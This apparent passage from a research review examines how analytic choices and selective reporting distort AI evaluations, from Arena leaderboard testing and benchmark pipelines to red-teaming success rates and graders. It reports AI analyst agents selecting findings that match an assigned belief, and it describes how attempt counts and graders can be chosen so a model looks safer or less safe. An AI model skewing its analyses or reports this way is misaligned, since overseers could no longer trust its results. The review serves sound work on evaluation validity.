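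Agents with anti-immigration views tended to find that immigration lowers support for welfare, while agents with pro-immigration views tended to find the opposite. The two groups' estimates of the change in support for each one-percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. In an earlier study of the same survey data, the estimates of human research teams with opposing views differed by 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap.

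Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relationship with welfare attitudes. A gap of 0.8 points remained, so the agents' choices must have produced it.

These results cover only the 137 analyses (86%) that passed an AI review for serious methodological errors, after another AI agent had repaired some of them. Human experts reviewed 40 analyses, three experts to each, and a majority passed 31. The AI verdict matched the human majority in 28 cases, but it would have matched in 31 if it had passed every analysis. Passing the AI review is therefore weak evidence that an analysis is sound. The reviewers also saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, so they could not tell what else the agent had tried.

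The agents' logs show that the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. The agents then used their results to decide what to try next, and the gap between the groups widened. For example, two agents with opposite views found essentially the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence of an effect, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were responsible and added controls for them. Miao and colleagues call this process exploration. It resembles Gelman and Loken's forking paths because the data influence which analysis comes next.

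The second process is selection. The main finding the agents chose was closer to their assigned belief than the average analysis from the tenth round. This is fishing, except that the agents selected for agreement with a belief instead of statistical significance. Both processes contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

The instructions may have strengthened the effect, because the agents in the immigration study were told to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible and were reminded at the start of every round to recall their perspective. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found a weaker influence of belief in about 5,000 AI analyses of three other data sets. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed the conclusions only modestly. Telling agents to look for supporting results had a much larger effect.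 The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones. Bertran and colleagues had fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, which left their agents less freedom, but this may not fully explain the weaker influence of belief, because Miao and colleagues still saw a gap when they did the same.

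### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the m-value, to show whether a reported result is unusual among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines other data. The m-value keeps the data fixed and imagines other analyses. If t₀ is the reported result, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a collection of acceptable ones, then

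m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}.

A result higher than all but 2% of the analyses therefore has an m-value of 0.04. The researchers estimated m-values for the immigration question, at a cost of about $100, by pooling 4,392 analyses that had passed the AI review. These analyses came from agents with positive, negative and neutral views.

They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If these analyses had been random draws from the same collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

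Another possible explanation is that the m-value depends on which analyses the agents happen to sample, and human teams may have used methods that the agents did not think of. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that does not appear in the agents' collection. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, point out that Miao's agents varied seven kinds of choice that the researchers had listed beforehand. Such lists can miss many choices. In a set of analyses from Bertran's study, where the agents had more freedom, a third of the 1,120 recorded decisions did not fit the categories prepared for them. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection with another company's model, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one AI model, but this check does not test whether the list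 of choices was complete.

An extreme analysis may also be the right one. Suppose 98 of 100 sampled analyses overlook an important difference between countries and find a positive effect, while two adjust for it and find none. The two better analyses then have an m-value of 2 × 2/100, or 0.04. A small m-value is a good reason to ask why an analysis came out differently, but it doesn't prove that the analyst chose the analysis for its result or that the result is wrong. Miao and colleagues suggest applying the idea to AI evaluations, where someone would first have to decide which prompts, settings and benchmarks count as reasonable alternatives.

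### What repeated runs and error bars can fix

Averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of run-to-run variation on a score, and an error bar shows how much remains. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that when an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers need about 9 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2 points at the usual 0.05 threshold. Detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36 runs of each.

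More runs do not help with the luck involved in which tasks a benchmark contains. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources of chance. For a benchmark with N problems and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(σ² + w/R) / N,

where σ² measures how much the model's chance of success differs between problems, and w is the average variance between runs on the same problem. Repetition shrinks only the second term. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts, and found that about 80% of problems were either solved every time or never. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. With intervals that allowed for the choice of problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were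 too close to separate. The figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature, and repetition would help more where many problems are of middling difficulty for the model.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On its 100 coding tasks, the uncertainty from rerunning the agents was ±0.4 to ±1.9 points, while the uncertainty from the choice of tasks was ±3.3 to ±5.5 points. The uncertainty from task choice matters for claims about coding ability in general, but not for comparing models on these particular tasks.

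Neither kind of error bar accounts for a setting that somebody chose because it favours one model. The averages from Bjarnason and colleagues show how much such a choice can matter. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training for coding, so a researcher might compare the two to see whether the training worked. Each figure below is the average of ten runs with one of two scaffolds, R2E-Gym or nano-agent.

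| Model | R2E-Gym, recommended temperature | R2E-Gym, temperature 0 | nano-agent, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9% | 22.3% | 16.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 19.2% | 20.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 34.9% | 35.4% | 63.8% |

On R2E-Gym, the training seems to raise the score by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures and lower it by 3.1 points at temperature 0. Run-to-run variation explains neither result, since even the smaller difference is about four times its standard error. The scaffold also matters. DeepSWE-preview nearly ties with Devstral 2 when both models run at their recommended temperatures on R2E-Gym, the scaffold DeepSWE-preview's developers used in training, but it trails by 43 points on nano-agent at temperature 0. A researcher who saw all these results could publish the most convenient comparison with ten runs and small error bars, and more runs would only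 make it look more certain.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend comparing models with each at its own best temperature. This prevents a shared temperature from putting one at a disadvantage, but readers cannot tell from error bars whether the researchers chose the temperatures on separate validation questions or searched equally thoroughly for every model.

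## Selection and comparability in published capability and safety claims

Readers of a published score can rarely find out how many versions of the model the developer tested first. Outsiders had a chance to count them on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, because developers were testing unreleased models there in public.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. Excluding ties, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

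In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million Chatbot Arena battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Between January and March 2025 they also ran about 5,900 battles themselves and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The answers pointed to 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. The site published scores only for models that became publicly available, so a developer could test many variants and release the one that scored best. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place on the leaderboard.

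Choosing the best of these scores is fishing rather than an unwitting forking path, because the developer knows it is choosing among results. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the gain from reporting the best of several variants. Its summary box mentions about 100 points from testing ten variants, but its main text gives about 50 points from 20. These figures are hard to reconcile because, by the best-of-N calculation, the first requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points and the second only 27. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated spread was arbitrary and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

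LMArena's figure counts only the gain from luck. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues use an approximate formula to estimate that the winner leads the average by 18 points, while the exact calculation gives 14. If the variants differ in quality, the winner leads by more, but most of its lead is real. Suppose the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and measuring each with 3,000 votes adds a standard error of 6.3. The winner will then score about 47 points above the average, with about 43 points due to a better model and 4 due to luck. This supports LMArena's argument that private testing mainly helps developers find their best model.

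The variant that Arena's voters like best may not be better at anything else, though. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. Raising the share of Arena data from 0 to 70% increased the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show how human voters would have voted.

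Singh and colleagues also submitted their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. Each margin was about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer who published only the higher of the identical copies' scores would still have gained 8.5 points over their average.

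Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said that Cohere had tested no private variants before the experiment. LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested more in early 2025 than OpenAI or xAI.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since April, still allows developers to test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant. A model tested this way has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its release. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the winning score, but readers still do not learn how many variants scored lower. Singh and colleagues had urged the site to publish every variant's score.

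### Developers' scores and independent reruns

A test with fixed questions and answers leaves less room for this kind of selection. The research group Epoch AI tested one model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and compared its scores with the published ones. The largest gap in a developer's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch measured 67.0%. None of the differences was significant (the lowest p-value was 0.32), and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

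The check would have caught large exaggerations but could have missed smaller ones. Epoch's standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so a published score had to be about 4 to 6 points too high to stand out. Seven of the eight scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's. On average, the seven were 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1 point, so chance could explain the difference.

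Such a check would hardly reveal some kinds of selection. If a developer had released the version of its model that did best on GPQA, or if the questions had leaked into the training data, Epoch would have reproduced much of the inflated score by asking the same questions. Developers can also leave out benchmarks their models did badly on.

Reruns are also not always fully independent. Epoch AI explains in an article on how benchmarking works that bugs at the companies hosting open models often distort scores, so evaluators have to experiment until they can reproduce a known score. The practice is sensible, but an evaluator who stops looking for bugs once the scores match makes agreement with the known score more likely. Epoch does not say whether this affected its GPQA check.

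Two honest scores may also be impossible to compare. Epoch found that four programs for running GPQA Diamond used different prompts and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. These differences mattered little on this test. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for 198 questions.

Evaluation choices matter more for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of that benchmark's 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems. On another agent test, the developer MiniMax measured a gap of 23 percentage points between scores from its own programming interface and scores from the standard one.

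An evaluator can run every model with the same scaffold, which makes the models easier to compare, or run each with the product built for it, which comes closer to showing its full ability. Both policies are reasonable, but scores from the two do not belong in the same ranking.

### Faults and choices in cybersecurity benchmarks

Tests of cybersecurity knowledge bear on safety because the same knowledge can help attackers and defenders. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight such benchmarks, totalling 48,662 questions, on ten models. They ran each benchmark as its creators had intended, as far as they could reconstruct this, and again with a standard evaluation pipeline. The pipeline kept the questions and correct answers but made settings such as the prompt format, output limit and scoring rule as uniform as possible. Between the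 two setups, every model except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

This result describes each model's largest move. Across all 80 combinations of model and benchmark, the median move was two places, and 35 moves were three places or more. One repaired model can also push several others down. Gemma-4 rose on all eight benchmarks, by three to seven places.

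Some of the changes in ranking came from software faults, and others from choices that competent evaluators make differently. The rankings reflect both, but Berriche and colleagues also measured many of the effects separately. The table gives these effects in percentage points for the affected models.

| Setting | Type | Median effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder in the prompt that four models misread | Fault | 81.3 | 90.9 |
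| Output stops at the first line break (one model) | Fault | – | 85.9 |
| Output limit below the provider's minimum (one model) | Fault | – | 81.1 |
| Rule for extracting answers | Choice | 1.3 | 79.7 |
| Scoring written answers or the probabilities of the options | Choice | 2.8 | 40.9 |
| Strict or partial credit for identifying attackers | Choice | 33.5 | 70 |
| Ignoring unreadable answers or counting them as failures | Choice | 55.9 (on a vulnerability-scoring task) | 99.8 |

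The faults could reduce a score to almost zero. GPT-5.4 got 0.3% on one benchmark because the output limit was invalid and the provider rejected every request. The score was above zero only because the scoring software found a few correct letters in the error messages. With a valid limit, the model got 81.4%.

The extraction rule usually made little difference, but in the most extreme case, Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% when its answers had to match the expected text exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. The rules for partial credit and unreadable answers typically had large effects. However, the 70-point gap for partial credit comes from comparing two benchmarks with different questions, and within one benchmark partial credit added at most 30 points. Leaving out unreadable answers can be reasonable when there are few of them, but on a task about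 the root causes of vulnerabilities, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, and leaving out the rest raised its score from 0.2% to 100%.

Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that the standard pipeline is one set of choices among several. When they resampled the questions, the larger changes nearly always kept the same direction, but they did not measure run-to-run variation.

### When attack success rates can be compared

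Claims about safety often rest on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce output its developer has forbidden. Testers report the results as an attack success rate, and readers compare these rates to judge which model is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence. Each rate must also measure its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity.

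Many comparisons of attack success rates are not meaningful because the testers counted successes differently. The rate is usually the share of forbidden requests on which testers succeeded at least once, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded, and testers may have made one attempt per request or hundreds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

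Suppose two systems are equally safe, and every attempt has a 2% chance of success against either. One team makes a single attempt per request on system A and reports a success rate of 2%. Another team makes 50 attempts per request on system B, counts the request as a success if any attempt works, and reports a rate of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. System B looks 32 times as dangerous only because its testers made more attempts per request.

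Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31% against the same model. The comparison used the most promising of 392 responses to each request for the method that scored 89%, but only a single response for the method that scored 31%. The second method may still be worse, but we can't conclude that from these success rates.

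Even when systems get the same number of attempts, their ranking can depend on that number. Suppose system C always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest, while system D complies with every request a fifth of the time. With one attempt per request, both have a rate of 20%. With ten attempts, C stays at 20% and D reaches 89%. Testers therefore need to say how many attempts they expect a real attacker to have.

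A success rate can also be invalid because the requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test compliance with OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, might break it for seven, and clearly would not for two. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category.

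### How graders change the rate

A further source of error is the grader, often another language model, that decides whether an attempt succeeded. If the true success rate is α, and the grader recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures, the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose half of all attempts against each of two systems really succeed. If the grader recognises 76% of the successes against the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, it reports a success rate of 46%. If it recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30% for the second system, it reports 60%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both systems, yet the second looks less safe.

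In practice, graders can disagree much more than this. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight language models the same 900 responses and marking instructions. The models classed between 1.0% and 24.8% of the responses as complying with a harmful request. Three small models caused most of the spread by classing compliant answers as evasive. Without them, the highest rate was about twice the lowest, and the ratio ranged from 1.7 to 2.8 across four sets of 900 responses.

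One of the small graders labelled no responses in another of these sets as compliant. It still agreed with the reference grader on 78% of the responses, because most were clear refusals. The low compliance figures were probably wrong, since human annotators found 27% and 28% compliance in samples from two of the sets.

Graders can also count too many successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published grading methods with human labels. On a set of responses without outright refusals, more than a third of the successes reported by one widely used method were failures according to the human labels.

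Bin Safi also recorded how rulings on ambiguous responses, made after the labelling, changed one grader's results. For example, a model asked how to steal card data might instead explain how to protect it, which could count as a refusal or an evasion. The rulings raised the share of responses that were not refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the share classed as compliant barely changed. Bin Safi reports every step, but such rulings would be an example of the garden of forking paths if a researcher let the results guide them and did not report them.

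### Selection in either direction

Developers who advertise a model's abilities want a high score, so readers know which way to expect the bias. Safety claims can be biased in either direction. A developer who wants a model to look safe can allow one attempt per request and choose a grader that misses cases where the model complied. A critic, or the inventor of a new attack, can allow hundreds of attempts, include requests that are barely harmful and choose a grader that readily counts responses as successful attacks. Both can report their results accurately. Neither the studies of attack success rates nor the experiments that repeat an evaluation show how often people make choices like these to get the result they want.

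The same reversal affects tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer promoting GPT-5.4's cybersecurity skills would investigate a score of 0.3% and soon find the fault, but one hoping to show that the model could not help attackers would have less reason to investigate.

### Preregistering experiments on AI agents

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes that researchers fix such choices in advance. The proposal concerns behavioural experiments in which AI agents replace human participants in economic games, moral dilemmas or negotiations. To show why this is needed, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported a strong human-like effect, no effect or the opposite effect.

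Before collecting data, researchers would register the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the temperature and other settings, and the limits on tokens and retries. They would also register the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for excluding malformed or refused answers. If a language model scores the answers, they would register its version and instructions too. They would disclose how many prompts and models they had tried in pilot tests, since they could otherwise try many versions and register only the one that worked.

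Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions without anyone noticing.

In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of the eight benchmarks, and in 44 of the 72 cases the documentation either omitted the setting or did not match the released software. This gives reason to doubt Vaccaro's view that ordinary benchmarking is less vulnerable because its test sets and measures are fixed. A registered plan could fix these settings for one study, but it would not make separate studies comparable. If one team registered one attempt per request and another registered 50, both could follow their plans and still publish rates of 2% and 64% for equally safe systems.

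Another objection is that researchers have made some of their most important discoveries about AI models while exploring without a plan, and that compulsory preregistration could discourage this. Vaccaro takes the concern seriously and would let researchers keep exploring freely, as long as they label the results as exploratory and, where warranted, confirm them in a preregistered follow-up. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly do not object to red teaming that serves as an "existence proof". A single forbidden answer shows that a model can produce it, however many attempts the tester made. The number of attempts matters when the tester claims to know how often the model fails or claims that another model is safer.
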